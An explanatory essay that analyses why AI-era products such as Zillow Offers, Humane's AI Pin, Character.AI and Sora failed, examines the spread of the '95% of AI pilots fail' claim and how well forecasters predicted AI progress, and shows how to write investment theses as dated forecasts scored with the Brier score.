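A product that works well enough can still fail if its maker is wrong about who will want it, what it will cost to run, or what larger companies will do. These beliefs are usually easier to check than beliefs about future technology, because the customers and competitors already exist.

### Zillow Offers

In 2018 Zillow, an American property website known for its automated estimates of home values, began using its pricing models to buy homes. Its service, Zillow Offers, made owners quick cash offers, then did light repairs on the homes it bought and resold them. In 2019 the chief executive, Rich Barton, set a target of 5,000 purchases a month within three to five years.

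A pricing model can be right on average about all homes and still be too high on the ones its owner buys. Sellers know about the damp basement and the noisy neighbours, and they can turn down a low offer. Suppose a company makes offers on 300 homes, each really worth $300,000, and its model is as likely to be too low as too high:

| Model's error | Offers | Owners who accept | Homes bought |
|---|---|---|---|
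| $20,000 too low | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| None | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| $20,000 too high | 100 | 70% | 70 |

The average overpayment on the 120 homes it buys is

(70 × $20,000 − 10 × $20,000) / 120 = $10,000

Checking the model against every sale in the city would not reveal this problem, because the model's average error across all homes is zero. The company has to check the model's errors on the homes it bought.

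A rising market can hide the problem even then. If the company pays $310,000 for a home worth $300,000 and prices rise 1.5% a month, the home sells four months later for about $318,000, an apparent profit of $8,000 before costs. If prices stop rising, the company loses $10,000 on the same purchase, before costs.

Zillow bought 1,856 homes in the first quarter of 2021, 3,805 in the second and 9,680 in the third. It sold only 3,032 in the third quarter, so it had committed most of the money before it could learn what those homes would sell for. In November it announced that it would close its home-buying service and cut about a quarter of its staff. It had already written down the value of its homes by $304 million, and its home-buying division lost $881 million that year.

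Zillow's loss probably had causes other than overpaying for the homes whose owners accepted its offers, because it had faced that problem since 2018. Barton blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices several months ahead. Press reports said managers had also raised offers to catch up with a competitor, Opendoor. If so, the model was only partly responsible. Opendoor kept buying after Zillow stopped, which suggests Zillow had made mistakes of its own. But Opendoor then lost $928 million in the third quarter of 2022, when the housing market weakened, so the business may also be riskier than either company believed.

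Zillow could have tested its belief by holding purchases steady until it had resold one batch of homes. It could then have subtracted the general rise in local prices from each sale price and compared the result with the model's estimate on the day of purchase. Outsiders could run a rougher version of this test from public records. Analysts at KeyBanc compared asking prices with purchase prices for 650 of Zillow's homes and found that it had listed about two thirds for less than it paid, but they published this only just before the closure.

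### Humane's AI Pin

Humane's founders, two former Apple employees, believed that people wanted something to replace the phone. Their AI Pin, a small device worn on clothes, answered spoken questions, took photographs and projected text onto the wearer's palm. It cost $699, plus $24 a month. Humane raised $230 million, according to InternetUA's *ШІ-стартапи та проєкти закриваються. Які продукти не змогли втриматися на ринку* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch article.

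Reviewers who tried Humane's Pin in April 2024 found it slow, prone to overheating and often wrong. The Verge gave it four out of ten. Between May and August, customers returned more Pins than they bought, according to internal sales figures The Verge later obtained. Humane had shipped about 10,000, though it had hoped to sell 100,000 in the first year. It also told owners to stop using the charging case because the battery might catch fire. In February 2025 it closed the business, and HP bought most of its assets for $116 million, about half of what investors had put in.

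The returns don't show whether people dislike the idea of replacing their phones or only disliked Humane's device. Someone who returned it for being slow and hot might have kept a faster, cooler one. In the month Humane closed, the maker of Ray-Ban glasses said it had sold two million pairs of the smart glasses it makes with Meta, which work alongside a phone and are useful as ordinary glasses. Buyers were apparently willing to wear a camera and an AI assistant, so Humane's mistake may have been asking them to give up their phones.

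Before designing any hardware, Humane could have tested whether people could manage without their phones. Since 2017, Apple has sold a watch with its own mobile connection, which lets people make calls and ask a voice assistant questions without a phone nearby. Humane could have paid a hundred people to leave their phones at home for two weeks, wear this watch and earphones instead, and note each time they missed the phone. If most of them missed maps, banking and looking at photographs, a better voice assistant would not have solved the problem.

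Advance orders would have been a worse test, because people will buy an interesting device to find out whether they want it. Rabbit reported selling 100,000 units of its R1, another AI gadget, soon after launch, although early reviewers called it unreliable and found few uses for it.

### Character.AI

Character.AI let people talk to AI characters, some based on famous figures and some that users invented. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on chatbots at Google, founded the company in 2021. Two years later it raised $150 million at a $1 billion valuation in a round led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026).

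Character.ai had the kind of engagement that consumer investors look for. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a court declaration by the company's chief executive, Colin Adams, which puts monthly users at about 12 million and the average active user's time at about 120 minutes a day.

An extra minute of use costs a social network almost nothing and gives it a chance to show another advertisement. A chatbot company has to pay for the computing behind every reply, so its heaviest users cost it the most. Character.AI spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays Koebler's reporting. Subscriptions brought in about $0.6 million in January 2024.

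The company then improved both figures. It moved to cheaper chips and adapted freely available models instead of building its own, and its computing bill for the first eight months of 2026 averaged $7.0 million a month. By August subscriptions were bringing in $2.8 million a month and advertising $2.5 million. Divided among 12 million users, the monthly figures are roughly:

Revenue: $5.3 million / 12 million ≈ $0.44 per user

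Computing: $7.0 million / 12 million ≈ $0.58 per user

The company still spent more on computing for the average user than that user brought in, even before staff costs. It was losing $8–9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026.

Character.AI had other problems by then. In August 2024 its founders returned to Google, which paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that included a licence to the company's technology. That October the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had died by suicide after becoming attached to one of the chatbots, sued the company, and other families also sued. Starting in October 2025, Character.AI restricted and then ended open-ended chats for users under 18. It settled several of the lawsuits in early 2026 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026)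 the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds."

Salaries and benefits averaged about $2.5 million a month in 2026. Together with computing, they came to $9.5 million a month, against revenue of $5.3 million, so the company would have lost about $4 million a month even with no legal bills or other costs. Koebler reports that the company called the business unsustainable even apart from its legal problems.

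But the lawsuits and regulators also frightened off investors, who might otherwise have covered the losses for longer. The gap between computing costs and revenue had shrunk from about $13 million a month in early 2024 to less than $2 million. Another year or two of funding might have closed it, or the company might have run out of ways to cut costs. Koebler's headline blames the economics of AI in general, which is too broad a conclusion to draw from one company that let most of its users talk for free.

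Press reports at the time said that the Google deal bought out the 2023 investors at a valuation of about $2.5 billion. If so, they made a good return because Google wanted the founders, even though the company's business did not work. A later investor who took that return as proof that companion chatbots were profitable would have been misled.

The remaining business is worth far less. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says a bidder has offered just over $32 million for the platform and plans to keep it running. It also says Disney will pay $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of its intellectual property. A court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8.

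In 2023, the company could have tested whether its engaged users would be profitable by limiting free use for a random 1% of users, offering them a subscription, and comparing what they paid with what they cost to serve. Another chatbot service, Figgs AI, reportedly attracted over a million users and closed in 2024 because giving the product away was too expensive, so the risk was publicly known by then.

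The safety problem needed a different test. Adults could have posed as lonely teenagers for a few weeks and recorded how the characters replied. An investor can't tell from an average of two hours a day whether people love a product or some of them have come to depend on it.

### Sora

OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI videos, in September 2025 and hoped it would start a new kind of social network. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), the company said the model behind the app might be "the GPT-3.5 moment for video," a reference to the model used in the first version of ChatGPT. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had.

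Downloads then rose to 3.2 million in November and fell to 1.2 million in January, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch*. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora. It set April 26 as the last day for the app and September 24 for the service that let other companies' software use the model.

Retention, the share of people who come back to a product, is better evidence that they found it useful than downloads, which show curiosity. RCTV cites figures from the research firm Sensor Tower that put Sora's retention at 2% after seven days and 1% after thirty. These rates are terrible, but they are hard to reconcile with other estimates of how many people used Sora. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that daily users peaked at about a million and soon fell to less than half that. The app had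 fewer than ten million downloads by the end of January, so 1% retention would leave fewer than 100,000 users. People who used Sora on the web may account for some of the difference.

Olivia Moore, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, made an optimistic estimate that was further off. Two weeks before the closure, she said Sora had three million daily users, according to TBPN Digest's *Andreessen Horowitz's Olivia Moore on top 100 consumer AI apps* (2026). Sensor Tower counted 4.7 million *monthly* users in March, so about two thirds of them would have had to open the app on any given day for her figure to be right. Moore also thought a pending partnership with Disney could bring AI to families. Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, but Axios reports that no money changed hands.

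Estimates of the cost varied even more. Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs* cites a Forbes estimate of about $15 million a day and an analyst's estimate of $1.30 per ten-second clip. The Journal later put the losses at about $1 million a day. At $1.30 a clip, someone who made all five free clips each day would have cost OpenAI $6.50 a day, or $195 a month, while its ordinary paid plan cost $20 a month. Even the Journal's lower estimate comes to about $2 a day for each of 500,000 daily users. In October 2025, Bill Peebles, who led Sora, publicly called the economics "completely unsustainable."

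These costs and the falling use would be enough to explain the closure, but OpenAI had other reasons too. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* mentions copyright disputes, worries that low-quality videos would hurt the brand, and competition from Anthropic in coding and business software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed its computing power for other products, according to Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator*. Even if Sora had broken even, closing it would have made sense if OpenAI could earn more by using the same chips for coding products.

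Sora's failure is therefore weak evidence that people don't want AI video. The belief that people would return every day to a social network of generated clips proved wrong. But Kling, a Chinese competitor, had 7.8 million monthly users in March, according to Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026). In *Why Sora failed*, Asplund expects ByteDance and Google to keep the consumer market, since they can pay for video with profits from their other businesses, and expects specialised tools to serve film-makers and businesses.

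OpenAI could have tested that belief by giving the app to a few thousand people, recruited in groups of friends, and counting how many still opened it in the fifth week, after the novelty had worn off. The test would have needed groups of friends because a social network is dull for anyone whose friends are not on it.

OpenAI did get an answer to the same question from the public launch within six months. At $1 million a day, the launch cost about $175 million up to the announcement, excluding development of the model. That is less than 1% of OpenAI's annualized revenue, which Asplund's firm put at $25 billion in February. Launching Sora and closing it quickly may have been a reasonable risk for a company of that size, but it would probably have bankrupted a startup.

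### Relay and the features that platforms absorb

Relay, which launched in 2021, automated office chores such as handling email. It hoped to become the new Zapier, the established tool for connecting different programs. It ended free access on August 15, 2026 and set September 14 as the last day for paying customers, according to Ghanaian Times' *AI automation startup Relay shuts down, staff joins Google's Chrome team* (2026). InternetUA attributes the shutdown to OpenAI, Google and other large companies having built similar automation into their own products.

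A platform can take a startup's customers without making a better product. Suppose a customer pays a startup $20 a month for automation worth $50 a month to them. A platform they already pay for then adds a version worth $35 a month to them, at no extra charge. The startup's product is now worth only $15 more than the free alternative, so the customer will cancel unless the startup charges less than $15. If running the AI costs the startup $10 a month per customer, it has less than $5 left for everything else.

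Huxe, which turned text into podcast-like audio, closed in May 2026 after similar features appeared on large platforms. The software company Notion decided to close its AI email program, Notion Mail, after noticing users preferred to let AI agents handle their inboxes. Yet Notion gets half of its recurring revenue from AI features, according to TBPN Digest. Customers will evidently pay for AI inside a product they already use, which helps the product's owner and hurts a newcomer selling the feature alone.

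Absorption is a plausible but unproven explanation for Relay's closure. Without customer and revenue figures, we can't tell whether customers left for ChatGPT, stayed with Zapier, or were always too few. Relay's founder, Jacob Bank, also took a senior job on Google's Chrome team, and some of the staff went too. An offer like that might lead a founder to close a small company that could have survived.

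Large platforms don't always win, either. Cursor grew rapidly even though GitHub was already selling Copilot. An investor who refused to fund any product that a platform might copy would have turned Cursor down.

Every few months, at almost no cost, Relay could have listed the ten tasks its customers automated most and tried each one in the latest versions of ChatGPT and Google's products. Once a platform could do most of them, Relay could have compared renewal rates between customers who had the platform's version and those who did not. If the rates were the same, the threat would have been smaller than it looked.

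A company that learns early that too few customers want its product can still return some money to its investors. Convictional, a Canadian startup that had sold e-commerce software, switched to making an alternative to the workplace chat program Slack and could not find enough customers. In August 2026 it announced that it would close and return money to its investors, as Nichols (2026) reports in *Convictional to shut down, return investor money, after AI-era pivot falls short*.

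## Confident errors by people who doubted AI

Doubters' mistakes usually get less attention than enthusiasts', because a failed company leaves angry investors, while few people go back to check an old prediction of failure. One sceptical claim about AI did get plenty of attention. In August 2025, journalists, executives and investors began repeating that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, although the research behind the number did not show this.

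### Where the 95% came from

The number comes from Project NANDA, a group then based at the MIT Media Lab that develops technical standards for AI agents. Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) did the research for *The GenAI Divide* between January and June 2025. They interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

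Their summary begins with the claim that 95% of organisations "are getting zero return" from generative AI. They do not explain how they calculated this. The only matching figure is in a chart of how far organisations had got with two kinds of tool:

| | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Tools for a specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

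The 95% without a successful task-specific tool include the 80% that had never piloted one. Among those that had, the success rate was 25% (5 / 20). For general-purpose chatbots, it was 80% (40 / 50).

The difference between 5% and 25% could change a company's decision. Suppose each pilot costs $100,000 and a successful one earns $1 million. Twenty pilots cost $2 million. If 5% succeed, the company gets one success and loses $1 million overall, but if 25% succeed, it gets five and gains $3 million.

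Challapally and colleagues also defined success in more than one way. For the chart, a tool succeeded if users or executives said it had caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, success meant deployment beyond the pilot with measurable targets, and they measured the return six months after the pilot. A tool that saved a little money, or began to pay off in the eighth month, could therefore count as a failure. In *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, Raynovich quotes Kevin Werbach, a Wharton professor, who pointed out that missing the first standard is not the same as getting zero return. Challapally and colleagues warned that six months might be too short for complex systems.

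The sample was also small. If the 5% came from the 52 interviews, it represents two or three organisations. With three successes out of 52, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 16%. That range assumes a random sample, but the interviews covered only organisations willing to talk about their AI projects.

### How the number spread

The claim spread widely after Fortune published Estrada's *MIT report* (2025) on August 18. Estrada wrote that the research was based on 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, two to three times the numbers in MIT's own report. Three days later, Kahn (2025) repeated the larger numbers in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*. A reporter could have checked them, since Ramel (2025) had already given the correct figures on August 19 and told readers where to find the report.

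Most people called it "the MIT study", which made it sound more authoritative than it was. MIT later described it as unpublished work that had not been peer-reviewed.

On August 19, the Nasdaq index fell 1.4%, Nvidia 3.5% and the software company Palantir 9.4%, according to Fortune (2025). Nolan (2025) wrote in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of 'bubble' in AI* that the report seemed to have set off the selling "in part." The selling may also have had other causes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested days earlier that investors might be in a bubble, and a short seller had just renewed an attack on Palantir, according to Fortune's *Experts say the market's AI anxiety will 'punish those chasing the froth'*.

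Kahn noted that earlier surveys with similar results had not hurt share prices, such as a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Capgemini, which found that 88% of AI pilots never reached production. He thought investors in 2025 were looking for reasons to sell. This would fit the model of information cascades, in which weak public news can bring out doubts that investors already had, but we can't tell the causes apart using a single day's prices. The effect was also small. Fortune reported that the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, ended August only 0.16% lower than it began.

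### Wiblin's reconstruction

In February 2026 the podcast host Rob Wiblin revisited the report and explained the mistake about the 80% of organisations that had never run a pilot. He argued that a 25% success rate was impressive, given the high standard for success and the weakness of AI models in 2024 (Wiblin, 2026). He also pointed out that workers at more than 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, a finding that few people remember.

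Wiblin is right about the arithmetic, but the 25% is no more reliable than the 5%. A fifth of 52 organisations is about ten, and if three of those ten succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Wiblin also describes a quarter of the projects as quickly turning a profit, although a tool could count as a success by raising productivity alone. The episode's written summary says that over 90% of *staff* regularly used tools like ChatGPT. The 90% in the report is a share of companies, though Challapally and colleagues add that almost everyone used such tools in some form. Wiblin concludes, more cautiously and with better support, that the study is too weak to teach us anything new about AI in either direction.

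Wiblin also criticised the report for not disclosing a conflict of interest. All four authors worked on AI agents or the systems that connect them. They concluded that existing tools were failing because those tools could not learn or remember, recommended agents that could, and named NANDA among the technologies that would help. Kahn saw no sign that they had skewed the results, and they may well believe what they wrote. But anyone who discounts a founder's optimism because the founder has something to sell should discount the authors' pessimism about existing tools too.

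### What survives of the report's argument

The report's more modest argument is plausible. Companies found it much easier to adopt general chatbots than tools for a particular task, and the interviews suggest why. One lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on software for analysing contracts, but she kept using ChatGPT for drafts because she could guide it towards what she wanted. Still, she would not rely on ChatGPT for important contracts, because it forgot her clients' preferences and repeated its mistakes. Other users complained that they had to supply the same background every time.

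Kahn's summary of the report understates the technology's limits by attributing the problem to how companies used the technology and not to the technology itself. A tool that cannot learn from corrections has a technical limit, even if a better-organised company would get more out of it.

The advice to buy tools instead of building them is weaker. Challapally and colleagues say that about 67% of projects with outside vendors reached deployment, compared with 33% of tools that companies built themselves. If every pilot belonged to one of these groups, the overall success rate would be between 33% and 67%, but their chart gives 25%. The chart may use a different definition of success. Or the two figures may be shares of all successful deployments, since they add up to 100% and appear in a table under that description. We would then need to know how many companies tried each approach to work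 out either success rate, and Challapally and colleagues say they lack precise data on this.

Critics offered weak evidence too. Raynovich's firm had collected more than 130 cases of companies that reported gains from AI, and Raynovich argued that this made a 95% failure rate impossible. These cases show that AI can help a company but not how often it does, and Raynovich admitted that the collection was biased towards success.

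Many companies probably struggled to turn AI pilots into profit in early 2025. It is unclear how many, and any figure from that time would be out of date because the models have improved so much since then.

### How well forecasters predicted AI progress

Forecasts with stated probabilities are better evidence about doubters than one famous number. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people made predictions about AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and other subjects. Some were experts in these fields, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly about world politics. By the middle of 2025, 38 of the questions had answers, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

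AI did better than both groups had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
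| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the three benchmark results were independent, the superforecasters' own numbers would imply a chance of only about 1 in 740 that all three would happen:

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 ≈ 0.00135

The three results were not independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all three scores. Even if the scores always rose together, the chance of all three results could be no higher than the smallest of their individual chances, 7.2%, or about 1 in 14. The superforecasters were therefore probably too doubtful about AI, but three misses with a common cause are weaker evidence of this than three independent misses would be.

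These forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost much less than it did. The median superforecaster predicted $4.50 a kilogram for 2024 and the median expert $3.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. They also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. So a good record on other subjects is a limited reason to trust someone's doubts about AI.

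A second group did better at predicting AI. Epoch AI, a research group, helped review forecasts that 421 people made around the end of 2024 about where AI would be a year later. Most of their benchmark forecasts were close. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best model scored 40.7%. The forecasters were somewhat too optimistic about one programming test (forecast 88%, actual 80.9%) and too pessimistic about a cybersecurity test (forecast 62%, actual 82%).

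The survey's respondents were much further off about revenue. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Some of the error came from the survey itself, which gave them a starting figure that was a few months old. But Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure, $6.4 billion, would still have given only $19.2 billion. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, so even enthusiasts can underestimate how much customers will pay for AI.

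This comparison doesn't prove that enthusiasts forecast better than doubters. The second group forecast one year ahead instead of three, and most of its members had found the survey through an AI newsletter or social media. Within that group, people who expected human-level AI later did about as well as those who expected it sooner. In the 2022 tournament, too, short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to views about long-term risks.

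Some later forecasts were still too low. In a survey that closed in December 2025, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, years earlier than forecast, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and earlier models had solved three between them. The improvement was smaller than the percentages suggest.

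### One early success and a 60% forecast

That survey was part of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks experts for forecasts about AI. One question was about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of them by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. They answered in August and September 2025, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

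On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, found with the company's AI, Claude. The next day, other mathematicians confirmed by computer that every step was valid (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another of the problems, about the equations of fluid flow.

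The median expert gave the event a 60% chance, and it happened. As with Gartner's metaverse forecast, a single result is weak evidence about calibration, so this one doesn't show that 60% was badly calibrated.

The timing is more surprising than the event. Suppose that the chance was the same every month for fifteen years, or 180 months. The chance that a forecaster would then give to the event happening within the first 14 months is

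1 − (1 − *p*)^(14/180)

where *p* is the forecast for the whole period. For three of the panel's forecasts, this gives:

| Forecast for 2040 | Implied chance by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 30% | 2.7% |
| 60% | 6.9% |
| 81% | 12.1% |

The early proof was more than four times as likely under the 81% forecast as under the 30% forecast, so it is evidence for the more confident experts. But it was surprising under every panelist's forecast, and events with a 7% chance do happen. The experts may also have expected the chance to change from year to year.

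The proof matters more when considered with the other results, because most of the wrong forecasts about what AI could do were also too low. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected to wait until 2035 for one. Someone whose AI forecasts are repeatedly too low should raise the next one, even if no single result proved them miscalibrated.

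### Good companies that investors declined

Investors make the same kind of mistake when they turn down a company that later succeeds. Few of them publish these errors, but Bessemer Venture Partners, an American venture firm, lists some of its own in an "anti-portfolio" on its website.

The list includes Google, Facebook, eBay and FedEx. Bessemer says it declined FedEx seven times. It also gives reasons for its decisions. One partner told a Facebook founder in 2004 that an earlier social network, Friendster, had already won. Another put down a deposit on a Tesla in 2006 but would not invest because the company was losing money on its cars. The firm thought Apple was outrageously expensive at a valuation of $60 million. Apple was worth about $1.8 billion, roughly thirty times as much, after its first day on the stock market in 1980.

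Some of these reasons were true, but they weren't enough to decide whether to invest. Tesla was losing money, but an investor also needed to ask whether its costs could fall. In January 2010, the partner considering Airbnb was impressed but thought $40 million was too high, and planned to talk again in May. Airbnb's monthly revenue tripled by March, and in April it raised money at one and a half times that price. Waiting for more evidence was reasonable, but the evidence came sooner than the partner had planned for.

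A long list of missed successes doesn't show that an investor has poor judgement. Suppose an investor declines 1,000 companies. Each has a 1% chance of returning fifty times the money invested and will otherwise return nothing. On average, a dollar invested would have returned 50 cents, so the investor was right to decline them all, even though about ten will become huge successes. If each success had returned two hundred times the money, the average would have been $2 and declining them all would have been a mistake, but the list of missed successes would be the same.

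Bessemer also has something to gain from publishing the list, which makes the firm look honest and reminds founders that it once had access to the people who started Google and Facebook. An investor with fewer successes might find the same admissions more embarrassing.

### Why doubt attracts an audience

Doubt can be useful to people whether or not it is correct. An executive who has put off buying AI tools can cite the 95% figure as a reason to wait longer. An investor who already wants to sell can use it to justify the decision to colleagues, and a journalist gets a surprising headline. Wiblin thinks the claim spread partly because many people badly wanted to believe it.

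A doubter can also earn a reputation for prudence without checking much evidence, because most new companies fail and someone who dismisses them all will usually be right.

Enthusiasm can be just as emotional as doubt. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge treats hype and "anti-hype" as similar reactions. It tests the 95% report and a more favourable Wharton report by making the strongest case against each.

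### What someone who says "it is hype" has to prove

"It is hype" can mean several things. The product may not work, or it may work but attract too few customers. Customers may pay for it, but less than it costs to run. Or the business may be sound but its shares too expensive. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others. Gary Marcus's case against generative AI, for example, is partly financial, so a higher benchmark score is not enough to refute it. The 95% figure was about the adoption of one kind of tool, but investors treated it as a judgment on AI as a whole.

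Showing that a product's promoters have claimed more than their evidence supports doesn't show that the product will fail. Predicting failure requires evidence of the same quality as predicting success.

When an investor is deciding whether to fund a company, the burden of proof is on the people asking for money. The investor can say no because the evidence is too weak, without proving that the company will fail. But an investor who bets against the company's shares, or advises a customer not even to test its product, is making a claim of their own. A lack of evidence that the product works is not enough to support that claim, especially if nobody has run a fair test.

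Doubters also need to separate what AI has not done from what it will not do. In August 2026, Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* correctly said that Claude had not proved the Riemann hypothesis. But anyone who concluded from the article that Claude would not prove it soon was wrong, because Claude had done so by November.

In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt wrote a series of posts mocking exaggerated predictions about AI. The discussion led to a bet on whether AI could write a mathematics paper good enough for a prestigious journal. By August 2026 Litt had conceded, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. Litt's forecast was wrong, but Litt handled doubt better than most, because the bet made clear what would count against the forecast and Litt accepted the result.

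## Writing a thesis as dated forecasts and keeping score

Daniel Litt could concede a bet about AI and mathematics because both sides had agreed what would count as losing. An investor or product leader can get much the same benefit without an opponent by splitting a thesis into a few claims and giving each one a date, a probability and a resolution criterion. The criterion is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the claim came true.

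### Splitting the thesis

Suppose a founder raising money for an AI agent company says that agents will replace most business software by 2029. Whether the investment pays off depends on what agents can do, what they cost, how many customers adopt them, who keeps the profit, and the price of the shares. An investor might turn the first four into forecasts like the ones below. The probabilities are invented, and real ones should start from how often similar claims have come true.

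| Claim | Resolution criterion | Probability if the earlier claims came true |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | By the end of 2027, an agent on public sale completes 90% of 200 listed office tasks without correction | 0.8 |
| Cost | By the end of 2028, it does those tasks for less than the price of the programs it would replace | 0.7 |
| Adoption | By the end of 2029, more than half of the companies in a named survey have replaced most of their 2026 software with agents | 0.6 |
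| Profit | In 2029, companies that sell only agents earn more from this work than AI labs and older software companies do | 0.5 |

The chance that all four come true is

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.17

Each step has at least a 50% chance of happening, so the thesis can sound convincing to someone who considers the steps one at a time. The chance that the first three all happen, and that agents replace most business software in this way, is 34%. Even if the founder is right about that, the investor could still lose money if other companies keep the profit.

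If all four claims come true, the shares must be worth about six times what the investor paid for the investment to break even on average, assuming they would otherwise be worthless. The investor therefore also needs to write down what the company would be worth at the end of 2029 if the claims come true, and why.

The adoption figure in the table is the chance of adoption *if* agents are capable and cheap, which is easy to confuse with the overall chance. The overall chance already includes the risk that agents don't work, so multiplying would count that risk twice.

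Finally, the investor notes what would change each probability. For example, if the cost of running an agent through the 200 tasks has not halved by the middle of 2027, the probability of the cost claim might fall from 0.7 to 0.4, which lowers the chance that all four claims are true to about 10%. Without such a note, the investor may be tempted to dismiss bad news as unimportant after it arrives.

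### Writing a resolution criterion

A claim with a number and a date can still be ambiguous. For his Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. "Rate" could mean the number of colds or the number of people who catch one. A human forecaster put the chance at 5–10%, depending on the reading. According to an AI forecaster's answer, the United States does not routinely count colds, so a real fall might be hard to confirm.

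The adoption claim has a similar weakness. A company might keep paying for its old accounting program because its AI agents work inside it, even though no employee opens the program. The investor should decide now whether that counts as replacement, and choose someone without a stake to rule on doubtful cases, because a founder who gets more money when a claim comes true has a reason to satisfy its wording without achieving what the investor meant by it.

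### When splitting makes everything look unlikely

FutureSearch's AI forecaster gave the halving of colds a 7% chance. It listed requirements that would all have to be met, including defeating more than 200 viruses, getting approval in time and persuading people to use the treatments. The estimate may well be right, and another company's system gave 8.8%. But each extra requirement lowers the combined probability, so someone who adds enough of them can make almost anything look unlikely.

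Suppose the investor divides the capability claim into eight tasks and gives an agent a 90% chance of mastering each. If the tasks were independent, the chance of mastering all eight would be

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

But one improvement in the underlying model would probably help with most of them. If an agent that has mastered the earlier tasks has a 98% chance of mastering the next one, the answer is almost twice as high:

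0.9 × 0.98⁷ ≈ 0.78

A chain also leaves out other routes to the same result. Companies might adopt agents that cost more than their software because the agents save staff time. If there is a 20% chance of adoption without lower costs, the overall chance of adoption rises from 34% to 38%:

0.8 × (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.38

Estimating the chance of the whole thesis before splitting it into parts helps an investor catch mistakes. If the direct estimate is 50% but multiplying the chances of the parts gives 17%, at least one estimate is wrong, and the investor should look for a risk they overlooked or counted twice. Splitting a claim further helps little without separate evidence about each piece.

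### Keeping score with the Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose an investor makes ten claims at 90% and six come true:

(6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33

The same ten claims at 60% would score

(6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24

Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than the confident investor did. The investor who said 60% every time was perfectly calibrated but scored only slightly better than that, because they could not tell which claims would come true. Someone who gave 80% to the six true claims and 30% to the four false ones would score 0.06.

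Exaggerating doesn't help. If a person believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, the score they should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

This is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so the best strategy is to state what one believes.

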